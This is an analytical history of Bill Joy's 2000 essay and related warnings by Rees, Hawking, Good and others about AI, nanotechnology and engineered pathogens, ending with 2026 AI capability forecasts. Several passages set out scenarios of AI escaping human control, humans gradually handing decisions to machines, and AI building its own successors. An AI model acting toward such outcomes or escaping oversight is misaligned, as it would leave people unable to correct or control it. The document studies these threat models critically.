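# Early warnings about AI, nanotechnology and engineered pathogens: Bill Joy, Martin Rees and Stephen Hawking

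## Who Joy, Rees and Hawking were, and the warnings they drew on

Three prominent figures in science and technology warned the public that new technologies might wreck civilisation or end the human species. The American computer designer Bill Joy did so in an essay for *Wired* magazine in April 2000, the British astronomer Martin Rees in a 2003 book, and the British physicist Stephen Hawking in lectures, interviews and articles from 2001 until his death in 2018. They were chiefly concerned with artificial intelligence, genetically engineered pathogens and nanotechnology (the making of materials and machines at the scale of molecules).

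Joy, Rees and Hawking drew mostly on older ideas. Physicists had worried publicly about the atomic bomb since 1945, biologists had once suspended some of their own experiments, and a statistician had described runaway machine intelligence in 1965.

### The three men

Joy, born in 1954, made his name as a graduate student at Berkeley, where he wrote the text editor vi and led work on Berkeley Unix, an operating system that helped spread the internet's protocols. He co-founded the workstation maker Sun Microsystems in 1982 and was its chief scientist by 2000, having worked on the SPARC microprocessors and the Java programming language. John Markoff (2000), covering Joy's essay for the *New York Times*, ranked him among the country's leading technical authorities and noted that he had co-chaired a presidential commission on the future of information technology. Joy (2000) was more modest in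 *Why the future doesn't need us*, calling himself "more a computer architect than a scientist". He also wrote that in all his years of designing software and chips he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine.

Rees, born in 1942, was a research professor at Cambridge and had been Astronomer Royal, an honorary post, since 1995. He had studied galaxy formation, quasars and the behaviour of matter near black holes, and had written several popular books on cosmology. He became president of the Royal Society and a member of the House of Lords in 2005, after the book, and these positions later gave his warnings institutional weight.

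Hawking, also born in 1942, held the Lucasian chair of mathematics at Cambridge, which had once been Newton's. He and Roger Penrose had proved that, under broad conditions, general relativity implies singularities, places where the theory breaks down. In 1974 he calculated that black holes give off radiation and slowly lose mass. His book *A Brief History of Time* (1988) had sold millions of copies, and people who had not read it still recognised the synthetic voice he used because of motor neurone disease.

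None of the three was an AI researcher or a biologist, though Joy came closest because he built the machines on which AI would run. They all relied on other people's work for the technical substance of their warnings. Their reputations in cosmology and chip design got them an audience, but were weak evidence that they were right about what a virus or a learning program can do.

### Extinction and the collapse of civilisation

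When Joy wrote, the subject had no settled vocabulary. The term now in use, "existential risk", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He defined it as a risk where the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Bostrom reached the definition by sorting risks by scope and intensity. Scope can be personal, local or global. Intensity can be endurable, meaning the victims recover or cope, or terminal, meaning they die or suffer damage they can never repair. A stolen car is a personal, endurable risk, and a genocide is a local, terminal one. Existential risks are both global and terminal. A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover.

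The collapse of a civilisation can therefore be either an endurable disaster or an existential one. A war that killed billions of people and ended industrial society would be endurable if the survivors' descendants rebuilt after a thousand years, but existential if they never could, even though the species lived on. Bostrom classed a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as endurable. He was less sure about an all-out war between the United States and Russia, partly because he did not know whether people reduced to stone-age conditions would be any harder to wipe out than other animals.

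According to *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, people use "existential risk" more often for extinction alone than in its defined sense. The difference matters when judging forecasts, because a given chance that civilisation collapses this century is a much milder claim than the same chance of human extinction.

### The physicists and the bomb

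Bostrom suggests that the first man-made existential risk was the first atomic test, in July 1945. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, had wondered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Joy cites a figure of three in a million for the chance of this after they redid their calculations, and adds that Edward Teller, who had raised the worry, later said he could dismiss it entirely. We now know that such a fire was physically impossible. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, arguing that people can only act on the best estimate they have at the time, and in 1945 that estimate was above zero.

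After Hiroshima, some of the Manhattan Project's scientists became politically active. A group in Chicago founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which has carried its Doomsday Clock since 1947. The clock stood at nine minutes to midnight when Joy wrote. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, helped write a plan to place nuclear work under an international agency. The United States presented a version to the United Nations in June 1946, but the UN never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

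In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto calling on scientists to confer about the danger of nuclear war. It led to a longer-lived effort, the Pugwash conferences, which began in July 1957 when a small group from both sides of the Cold War met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The conferences let scientists discuss arms control privately, as individuals rather than as delegates. The organisation and one of its founders, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. It is hard to establish how much the meetings changed, because the talks were private and governments made the decisions. Joy thought the conferences had begun about fifteen years too late.

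The physicists had an advantage that Joy believed his own generation would lack: governments could find and count the things they wanted to control. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which are rare and take large plants to produce, and a nuclear test leaves traces that outsiders can measure.

### Biology: a renunciation, a treaty and a pause

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would unilaterally give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. According to Joy, the reasoning was that such weapons would take enormous effort to create but others could then copy them easily. American research would therefore end up arming hostile states and terrorists, and the United States would be safer if it had never done the work.

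The Biological Weapons Convention followed, opening for signature in April 1972 and coming into force in 1975. It forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no system of inspection. The Soviet Union signed it and went on to run a very large secret weapons programme, which the Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Joy cited these events as a model. The United States did keep to its renunciation, but the Soviet Union broke the treaty for years without the treaty's own procedures exposing it.

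The other precedent from biology concerned accidents. In the early 1970s researchers learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing DNA from one organism into another, usually a bacterium, which copies it every time it divides. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped. In 1974 he and others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold back from certain kinds of splicing until they understood the hazards.

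In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to end the pause. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, using sealed laboratories and weakened strains of bacteria that could not survive outside them. They also agreed to postpone the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along these lines in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

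Asilomar is the standard example of scientists restraining themselves, and it worked under favourable conditions. The field was small, and much of it relied on public grants, so a funding agency could enforce the rules. The participants also left out deliberate misuse, which is a large omission for anyone applying the example to terrorism.

### Machines that design machines

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German ciphers during the Second World War. In 1965 he published the argument that most later warnings about AI repeat in some form. He called a machine "ultraintelligent" if it could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, and reasoned from there. In the version that the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spells out, the steps run roughly like this:

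1. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine is better at it than any human.
2. It can therefore design a machine more intelligent than the best one humans can design.
3. Humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so the machine it designs can be more intelligent than itself.
4. The same reasoning applies to that machine, and to the next, which gives a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

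Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers points out that the idea assumes intelligence is a single thing that we can measure and compare between systems. It also requires each machine to do what it is capable of, which a war, a ban or lack of interest could prevent.

The size of the improvements matters too. If successive machines scored 100, 150, 175, 187.5 and so on, they would improve forever but never reach 200. For an explosion, the gains have to stay large from one generation to the next, and the four steps by themselves don't show that they will.

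Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, expected an intelligence explosion to end in either utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, was more hopeful, and opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In his best-known sentence, he calls it the last invention people need ever make, but those who quote the sentence often drop the ending. The film-maker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat also obtained a 1998 autobiographical note in which Good said he now suspected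 that "survival" in the paper's opening claim should read "extinction", because international competition would stop anyone from holding the machines back.

Good had expected his machine to be built by 2000, and academics largely ignored the paper. Two books published in 1999 brought machine intelligence to a wider public. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that computing power would keep growing exponentially in the new century, and concluded that people would merge with their machines and become nearly immortal. Chalmers, writing in 2010, thought this kind of extrapolation was a poor guide because the field lacked the right algorithms more than fast hardware.

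The roboticist Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, was blunter in *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*. He argued that market competition would be enough to displace humans, even without an intelligence explosion. Robot-run industries would compete for matter, energy and space, and would bid up prices until humans could no longer afford to live. He thought governments could delay this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output and using the money to support people. Joy took Moravec to believe that robots would still succeed us eventually.

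### Drexler's assembler

The physicist Richard Feynman suggested in a 1959 talk that people might one day arrange matter atom by atom. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, developed the idea into a programme in *Engines of Creation* (1986). His programme centred on the assembler, a hypothetical machine of molecular size that would hold reactive molecules in chosen positions so that they bonded exactly where its instructions required, rather than colliding at random as they do in ordinary chemistry. As evidence that such a machine could exist, Drexler pointed to living cells, where ribosomes build proteins piece by piece from genetic instructions.

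An assembler that could build almost anything could also build another assembler. The idea depended on this economically, because a single molecular machine would make nothing useful in a human lifetime, while a vast number might make large products very cheaply. In a later book, Drexler and his co-authors imagined goods that would cost no more than wood.

The danger came from the same property. Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous replicators might outcompete real bacteria and reduce the biosphere to dust within days, which he called "grey goo". He helped found the Foresight Institute to prepare society for such technologies. Bostrom noted in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* that his paper on existential risks began as a talk at one of the institute's gatherings. In 2000 nobody had built an assembler, and chemists disagreed about whether anyone could.

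### What was new in 2000

Markoff thought Joy's essay was novel because of who wrote it. He wrote that warnings about unchecked progress had typically come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. This is too strong as a general statement, because the atomic scientists and the biologists at Asilomar were firmly in the mainstream. It holds much better for the computer industry, whose leading figures almost all expected the benefits of their work to outweigh the harm. Danny Hillis, who had founded an early supercomputer company, told Markoff that very few technologists step back to look at the whole picture, and that most who do are optimists. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) called the essay a landmark and introduced Joy by describing the software and chips he had designed.

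Joy also departed from earlier warnings by treating genetics, nanotechnology and robotics in a single argument. The Asilomar meeting had been about microbes, and Good's paper about computers. Drexler had written about assemblers and artificial intelligence together, but mostly as sources of abundance. Joy thought all three technologies had two things in common. Their products could copy themselves, and a small group could make them with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large facilities. Governments had run the major weapons programmes of the twentieth century and could, in principle, decide to stop them, whereas companies were developing these technologies to sell.

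## Bill Joy's essay of 2000 and its argument

### How the essay came about

Joy dated his alarm to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. He was sitting with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studied consciousness, when Ray Kurzweil joined them. Kurzweil and Searle had just shared a panel at a technology conference, and they resumed their argument. Kurzweil said that technology would improve faster and faster and that people would turn into robots or merge with them. Searle answered that this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious.

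Joy had always dismissed such talk as science fiction. It bothered him now because Kurzweil, whose record as an inventor he respected, was describing intelligent robots as close at hand. Searle's objection was not much comfort, since a machine doesn't have to be conscious to take people's work or kill them. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and after reading it Joy felt sure that Kurzweil had understated the chance of a bad outcome.

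A second conversation shaped the essay's dates. Through the 1990s Joy had been relaxed about nanotechnology, because physicists had persuaded him that it might never work, or at least not soon. He had also expected chips to run into physical limits around 2010. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules do the job of silicon transistors, had become practical. Joy concluded that computing power could keep growing at its usual rate for another thirty years, and that the breakthrough to Drexler's assemblers would probably come within twenty. Much of the essay's urgency therefore rests on what a couple of researchers had told him about molecular electronics.

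Joel Garreau (2000) wrote in the *Washington Post* article *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction* that Joy had worked on the essay for six months and meant it to recall Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. The comparison is a little awkward, because Einstein's letter asked for more research and helped start the American bomb programme. The essay filled 24 pages of the magazine and runs to about 12,000 words, though Markoff gave its length as 20,000.

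*Wired* was an odd place to publish Joy's warning. According to the newsletter Faster, Please, in September 1999 the magazine had promised its readers they would soon be millionaires and asked what would happen if the Dow Jones share index reached 30,000 within four years. In the interview *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (2003), Joy told Spencer Reiss that the magazine had chosen the essay's title, and he stood by everything he had written.

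### Kaczynski, Moravec and Hillis

The passage in Kurzweil's book that troubled Joy most describes two possible outcomes in a world where machines do everything better than people. People might let the machines make all the decisions, handing over one after another because the machines decided better, until society became too complicated for any human to run. By then, switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". This could happen without anyone deliberately surrendering power or the machines seizing it. Alternatively, a small elite might keep control and no longer need anyone else's labour. A ruthless elite could kill everyone else, and a milder one could lower the birth rate until the rest died out. A kind one would keep them fed, occupied and psychologically adjusted, much as people keep domestic animals.

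Kurzweil's book does not name the passage's author, Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, until the next page. According to *The Unabomber's Ethics*, a paper on his case, Kaczynski killed three people and wounded 23 with bombs he sent to scientists and technology executives between 1978 and 1995. He had taught mathematics at Berkeley before moving to a cabin in Montana. The passage comes from a 35,000-word manifesto that he pressed two newspapers to publish by threatening to kill more people.

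One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured the computer scientist David Gelernter, a friend of Joy's, and Joy thought he could easily have been the next target. He called Kaczynski's acts criminally insane but admitted to seeing "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". He took from it a general point about unintended consequences. Overusing antibiotics had bred resistant bacteria, and spraying DDT had bred resistant mosquitoes, because people had intervened in systems whose feedback they didn't fully understand.

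Joy had been handing friends the book, having them read the passage, and watching their reaction when they learned who had written it. He does the same to his readers by printing the passage before naming its author. This made the essay memorable but also did it some damage. The Register complained at the time that sensationalists had seized on the extract, even though it was not Joy's thesis. In 2003 Joy told Reiss he wished web readers could tell more easily when he was quoting.

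Joy borrowed an example from natural history in Moravec's book. When the isthmus of Panama joined the two Americas, placental mammals from the north moved south. According to Moravec, their slightly better metabolism and nervous system let them wipe out nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec expected robots to do the same to humans in a completely free market. The analogy is loose, since opossums survived and spread into North America. Moravec also thought humans could hold on by passing laws that required the robot industries to be "nice".

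Joy then flew to Los Angeles to have dinner with Danny Hillis, whose knowledge of computing and physics he respected more than anyone's. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis was responding to Kurzweil's picture of humans merging with machines, and he was comfortable with the idea himself. Kurzweil's book quotes him as happy to take a silicon body if it let him live to 200. Hillis's answer is weak reassurance about the risk of extinction, because people can get used to a slow change that ends badly, as in Kaczynski's first scenario.

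Joy then recalled *The White Plague*, Frank Herbert's novel about a molecular biologist who loses his family to violence and takes revenge by releasing a plague he has designed. He added that we are lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician. Kaczynski's passage and Moravec's example of the marsupials are both about machines displacing people through ordinary economic life, without anyone intending harm. From this point on, Joy is mostly concerned with lone attackers like Kaczynski, whom technology might one day equip to kill millions. He never quite separates the two dangers, though they need different remedies, because keeping dangerous knowledge away from murderers does nothing to stop a society from slowly handing its decisions to machines.

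### The premises

Joy does not number the steps of his argument, but they can be set out like this:

1. The products of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR, for short) can copy themselves, so a single release or escape can grow into a catastrophe.
2. Knowledge alone is enough to use them, which makes possible what Joy calls knowledge-enabled mass destruction by individuals or small groups.
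3. Companies are developing them for profit and in competition with each other.
4. Defensive shields will either come too late or be as dangerous as the thing they defend against.
5. The only realistic option left is relinquishment, which means limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Self-replication turns an accident into a disaster. A bomb goes off once, but something that doubles every hour has more than sixteen million copies after a day if it doesn't run out of resources. In 25 years of work on computer networks, Joy had come to regard runaway copying as a familiar nuisance that could at worst take down a network. In a talk at Harvard in May 2000, he said that someone might soon distribute a "self-propagating bomb" as easily as someone had just distributed the "I Love You" computer virus, The Harvard Crimson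 reported.

The premise is much better supported for some of the technologies than for others. Bacteria and viruses already copy themselves, but nobody had built a nanoscale machine that could when Joy wrote. For robots, he simply asserts that it is "only a small step" from one intelligent robot to a species of them. To suggest that replication may be easier than people think, he cites a peptide, a short chain of amino acids, that helps to make copies of itself. But the peptide does this by joining two ready-made fragments that chemists have to supply. The Register thought this was still a very long way from machines that replicate.

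Joy supports his claim that knowledge is enough to build such a weapon by contrasting knowledge with uranium and plutonium. He argues that anyone can copy an idea and nobody can recall it once it is out. He gives no detailed example of a small group that could build such a weapon, and biologists still disagree about how much someone could do with a pathogen through knowledge alone.

Joy exaggerates when he says that GNR was being developed "almost exclusively" by companies. Governments paid for most of the Human Genome Project, and Joy himself had put Berkeley Unix on the internet for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. His underlying point holds up better. A company that develops a dangerous technology collects the profits but bears little of the loss if it goes wrong, and the market rewards nobody for publicising the danger. When Reiss asked him in 2003 why markets kept pouring money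 into these fields, Joy answered, "Because they don't have to pay the bill." In a footnote to the essay, he takes up a suggestion by David Forrest, who had written on the regulation of nanotechnology. Forrest reasoned that if the law made developers strictly liable for the harm they caused, none could cover the risk of destroying the biosphere, and so in theory none should begin.

Joy begins his discussion of defences with the American plan of the 1980s for a shield against Soviet missiles. He quotes the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that local defences might let through only a few per cent of the missiles but that a national shield was nonsense. He then discusses Drexler's proposal to protect the biosphere from rogue replicators with a kind of artificial immune system, also made of nanomachines. Joy objects that nothing could stop such a system from attacking the biosphere, as the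 body's immune system sometimes attacks the body. He also rejects escape into space, because most people would have to stay behind and those who left might take the problem with them.

Joy covers genetic engineering here in one sentence, saying that similar difficulties apply, but it isn't obvious that they do. A few nuclear missiles getting through would be a catastrophe, whereas an epidemic shrinks once each case infects fewer than one other person on average. If each case would otherwise infect three people, preventing somewhat more than two thirds of infections is enough to stop it. Imperfect defences can therefore work against a disease in a way that they can't against missiles. Joy doesn't discuss vaccines or disease surveillance.

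### What relinquishment would involve

Joy wanted governments to verify that people had given up the forbidden work. Inspectors would need access to commercial laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, and he conceded that people would resist the loss of privacy. He suggested new forms of intellectual property protection so that companies could open their work to inspection without losing it to competitors. He also wanted scientists and engineers to swear something like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on colleagues who broke it, even at high personal cost. This built on an appeal by Hans Bethe, one of the most senior surviving members of the Manhattan Project, who had called on scientists to stop all work on weapons of mass destruction.

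Joy never lists what should be given up. He accepts golden rice, a crop with built-in vitamin A, provided its developers take proper care, and he doesn't object to most of medicine or computing. He would presumably ban replicating assemblers and the means of designing a plague, but he doesn't say which robotics work he would ban, or whether his limits would have stopped work at his own company. He told Reiss that including a set of solutions would have made the essay less striking, and that he had afterwards published a short list of suggestions in the *Washington Post*. He had also written two book manuscripts and held both back, the first because it was a wake-up call that he thought nobody needed any longer, and the second because he wasn't satisfied with its prescriptions.

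By then he had also moved away from government enforcement. He told Reiss that centralised strategies don't work and that scientific communities would have to police themselves. When Reiss asked what would make scientists accept this, he answered "Catastrophe."

### Which premises carry the conclusion

Joy's conclusion depends on all three premises. Without self-replication, small groups might still do terrible things, but each attack would be limited by what the attackers could make, and extinction would be very hard to cause. If the work required a large plant or a rare material as well as knowledge, governments could control the plant or the material and leave the knowledge alone, as they have tried to do with uranium. If good defences were possible, there would be an alternative to giving anything up.

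Joy's argument for relinquishment doesn't depend on his claim about commerce, since relinquishment would be just as necessary if armies were doing the research. The commercial drive does make relinquishment less likely to succeed. Joy seems to have recognized this. In his interview with Markoff, he doubted that anyone could rein in such advances in the commercial world, a remarkable concession given that he saw relinquishment as the only realistic alternative.

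Joy's argument is weakest where it holds defence and relinquishment to different standards. He rejects shields because they would have to be nearly perfect. But if a handful of people with the right knowledge can destroy everyone, relinquishment has to be nearly perfect too, since one group that carries on in secret is enough. His claim that knowledge alone is enough for mass destruction therefore makes relinquishment look both necessary and nearly impossible to enforce. His best reply is that people should stop before the knowledge exists, when there is nothing yet to steal or copy, which is presumably why he thought the last chance to take control was approaching fast. That reply works only if researchers can tell in advance which lines of inquiry lead to catastrophe.

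None of this shows that the danger is unreal. Someone could accept everything Joy says about the threat and conclude that partial defences and partial restraint together are the best anyone can do, though they would leave a good deal of risk.

### Where the probabilities came from

Joy cites two estimates of the overall risk. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity a "better than even chance" of surviving. Joy notes that neither estimate includes terrible outcomes short of extinction.

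Joy gives no source, time period or reasoning for Kurzweil's figure, so it is best read as a remark by a self-described optimist.

Leslie's figure is better supported, but Joy leaves out its time span. In *The End of the World* (1996), Leslie put the chance of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", according to *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review of the book by the engineer Ronald Bracewell in Times Higher Education. Spread evenly, a 30% risk over five hundred years is about 7% a century. That is still alarming, but much lower than the risk readers probably inferred from an essay with forecasts for 2030. Garreau reported that Joy suggested "something like extinction" could come within two generations, which Leslie's figure doesn't support.

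Much of Leslie's estimate may also come from an abstract argument about probability, and little from the study of particular dangers. In *The end is nigh*, an article from the same year as the book, Leslie (1996) says he first put the risk over five centuries at about 5%, a "guesstimate" he made after considering nuclear war, germ warfare, damage to the ozone layer, runaway warming and other threats. He then raised it to 40% because of the doomsday argument, which the cosmologist Brandon Carter had devised in the early 1980s.

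The argument treats when you are alive as evidence of how long humanity will last. If humanity dies out soon, roughly one in ten of all humans who ever live are alive today, because the population has grown so fast. If humanity lasts many more centuries, the share might be one in 10,000. Being alive now is therefore about a thousand times more likely if humanity ends early. A prior risk of early extinction of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, and multiplying by a thousand gives odds of 5,000 to 95, or a risk of about 98%.

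Leslie's 40% corresponds to multiplying the odds by only about 13. He evidently discounted the argument heavily, and the article gives no calculation for the discount. The result also depends heavily on which long future one assumes. In *The Risk that Humans Will Soon Be Extinct*, Leslie supposes that humans spread across the galaxy, in which case perhaps only one in a hundred thousand would have lived as early as we do, making the comparison ten times more lopsided.

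In his footnote, Joy treats the 30% as Leslie's estimate before applying the doomsday argument, which would raise it. In the article, the dangers alone came to only 5%, which casts doubt on this reading. Bracewell objected in Times Higher Education that Leslie had examined the risks one by one but declined to combine them by standard methods, so his total was merely what he felt inclined to say.

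Leslie's total is also not an estimate of the danger from GNR. He thought grey goo was probably two or three centuries away. But he considered computers the main near-term threat, partly because they controlled nuclear weapons and partly because some AI researchers said it might be a good thing if machines replaced people altogether. Joy could have used this view of computers, which bears more directly on his case than the total does.

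### The Soviet programme as a test

Joy's main ground for hope was President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 and the convention that followed in 1972. He called it a "shining example of relinquishment". The essay doesn't mention that the Soviet Union signed the convention and then kept developing biological weapons in secret, although much of this was public by then. Ken Alibek, who had been second in command of the Soviet agency Biopreparat before he moved to the United States in 1992, had described the program in his 1999 memoir, *Biohazard*.

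The Soviet government set up Biopreparat soon after signing the convention and presented it as a civilian enterprise for medicines and vaccines. But its institutes developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox, and used new gene-splicing techniques to make bacteria that antibiotics could not kill. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. So the best-known act of relinquishment coincided with a rival's largest effort in the same field, which used one of the technologies Joy was worried about.

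The clearest outward sign came in April 1979, when anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had helped persuade Nixon's government to give up biological weapons, found the Soviet account plausible. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Meselson took a team to the city to map where the victims had been. He and his colleagues reported in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. They concluded that spores had escaped from it, which settled the cause fifteen years after the outbreak. Joy's source for the American renunciation is a talk Meselson gave in 1999.

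Part of Joy's case survives. Stopping American research may still have made the United States safer, because that research could have ended up arming other countries whatever the Soviet Union did. But the Soviet Union did not respond to the renunciation with restraint. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues didn't believe Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. Their reaction suggests that a promise nobody can check may do little to reassure a rival.

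Conditions were also much easier in this case than they would be for GNR. Only states were running such programmes, which needed large sites and staffs, and the United States had nuclear weapons to fall back on. If an organisation of that size could go undetected under a treaty, it is hard to see how anyone would find the small groups that Joy feared most.

Verification also requires telling forbidden work from permitted work. Joy writes that verification gets harder in direct proportion to the difficulty of distinguishing the two, and that GNR technologies "do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses". Together, these statements imply that GNR would be about the hardest case to verify. Biopreparat is an example of the problem. Its cover story was workable because the equipment for growing bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon.

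Joy asked for a verification regime "similar to that for biological weapons", but the Biological Weapons Convention had none. Diplomats in Geneva had been negotiating one since 1995. The American government rejected their draft in July 2001, saying that it would not catch violators and would put companies' secrets at risk.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which Joy mentions only in passing, would have supported his argument better. Under the convention, inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, and its members finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023, although Syria had used chemical weapons after joining. This shows that industry can operate under inspection. But the inspectors look for particular chemicals in measurable amounts, and they could not check for a kind of knowledge in the same way.

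### A million times as powerful

Joy made two forecasts about machines that we can now check, or almost check. The first was that by 2030 manufacturers would be able to build, in quantity, machines "a million times as powerful as the personal computers of today". A millionfold increase is about twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months over thirty years.

A fast personal computer in the spring of 2000 had a one-gigahertz Pentium III, a chip Intel sold for $990 apiece in orders of a thousand. At its theoretical peak, the chip could do about four billion calculations a second on 32-bit numbers, which carry roughly seven significant digits. How it compares with Nvidia's B200, an AI chip of the generation that came out in 2024, depends mainly on how precise the calculations are.

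| Precision on the B200 | Nvidia's peak figure, per second | Multiple of the Pentium III |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 37 trillion | about 37,000 |
| 32-bit | 75 trillion | about 19,000 |
| 16-bit | 2.25 quadrillion | about 560,000 |
| 8-bit | 4.5 quadrillion | about 1.1 million |
| 4-bit | 9 quadrillion | about 2.25 million |

The 64-bit row uses the Pentium III's 64-bit peak of about a billion calculations a second, and all the others use its 32-bit peak. The last three rows overstate the newer chip's advantage, because they compare its lower-precision calculations with the Pentium III's 32-bit ones. A 4-bit number can take only sixteen values, which would be useless for simulating the weather. But neural networks work surprisingly well at such low precision, and since Joy wanted the computing power for artificial intelligence, the low-precision figures are arguably the relevant ones. By that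 measure the industry reached his millionfold increase about five years early, though at 32 bits it is still short by a factor of about fifty.

His forecast looks worse when price is considered. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that a chip of this generation would cost $30,000 to $40,000, roughly 35 times what Intel charged for the Pentium III. Per dollar, the gain is about 32,000-fold at 8 bits and only about 540-fold at 32 bits. The B200 also draws around a thousand watts, against about thirty for the older chip. The price doesn't refute Joy, because he was talking about machines that manufacturers could build in quantity and didn't promise they would be cheap. For home computers, though, the better comparison is Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, which went on sale in 2025 at $1,999 and has about 26,000 times the Pentium III's speed at 32 bits.

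Joy was wrong about how computing power would grow, because molecular electronics did not replace silicon. Manufacturers kept shrinking etched transistors, put thousands of simple processors on each chip and lowered the precision of their calculations, so most of the gain goes to programs that can split their work into many parallel pieces. By 2003 Joy had already changed his expectations. He told Reiss that conventional silicon had at least a decade left and would improve performance by another factor of 100, or perhaps 1,000 with better algorithms, and that the familiar rate of improvement might end around 2014. This forecast was far more cautious than the essay's, but it still underestimated the progress of AI chips.

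### An intelligent robot by 2030

Joy based his second forecast on the first. The coming gains in computing power seemed to make an intelligent robot possible by 2030. He assumed that enough hardware would lead to intelligence. Chalmers's complaint about missing algorithms was partly right, because today's systems depend on methods that nobody had in 2000. But those methods only work well with enormous amounts of computing power, so Joy's attention to hardware was less naive than it looked for most of the years since.

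As of October 2026, AI systems do many kinds of intellectual work at or above the level of specialists. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a system can finish half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gave a figure of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. By May 2026, METR's figure for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In July 2025 the best score, on an earlier version of the set, was about 5%.

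AI agents are doing less well at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results in both cases.

People who follow AI closely disagree by decades about what comes next. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60%. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, found that its median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern neural networks, doesn't think language models can lead to human-level intelligence.

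Some of this gap comes from definitions. The institute's forecasters estimated when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a system could build its successor long before it met that standard. Joy's wording was much vaguer. If an "intelligent robot" only has to reason and act usefully on its own, his date looks about right or even late. If it has to match people in everything, including manual work, 2030 looks too early on most forecasts, though no longer absurd.

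Joy called it a small further step from an intelligent robot to one that makes evolved copies of itself. That step has not happened in the physical world, where building a robot still takes mines, chip plants and a long supply chain. The capable machines of 2026 are mostly software, and anyone who has the files and enough chips can run another copy within minutes, a kind of replication Joy had dismissed as a nuisance.

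## How technologists and scholars answered Joy

### The first reception

In July 2000 *Wired* printed about ten pages of replies to Joy's essay. A member of a mailing list for technology enthusiasts, in a post called *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), counted 85 writers. People on the list had already harshly criticised the essay, and the member had expected the magazine's readers to do the same, but most of the letters were favourable. Because the editors chose which letters to print, the letters are poor evidence of what readers in general thought, but they do show that Joy got a respectful hearing in a magazine where one might have expected mockery.

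In their introduction to the letters, *Rants & Raves* (2000), Wired's editors claimed that members of Congress and "President Clinton's inner circle" had joined the discussion, but they named none of them. The only federal official among the letter writers was a State Department employee who thought that merging with robots might be essential for long journeys in space.

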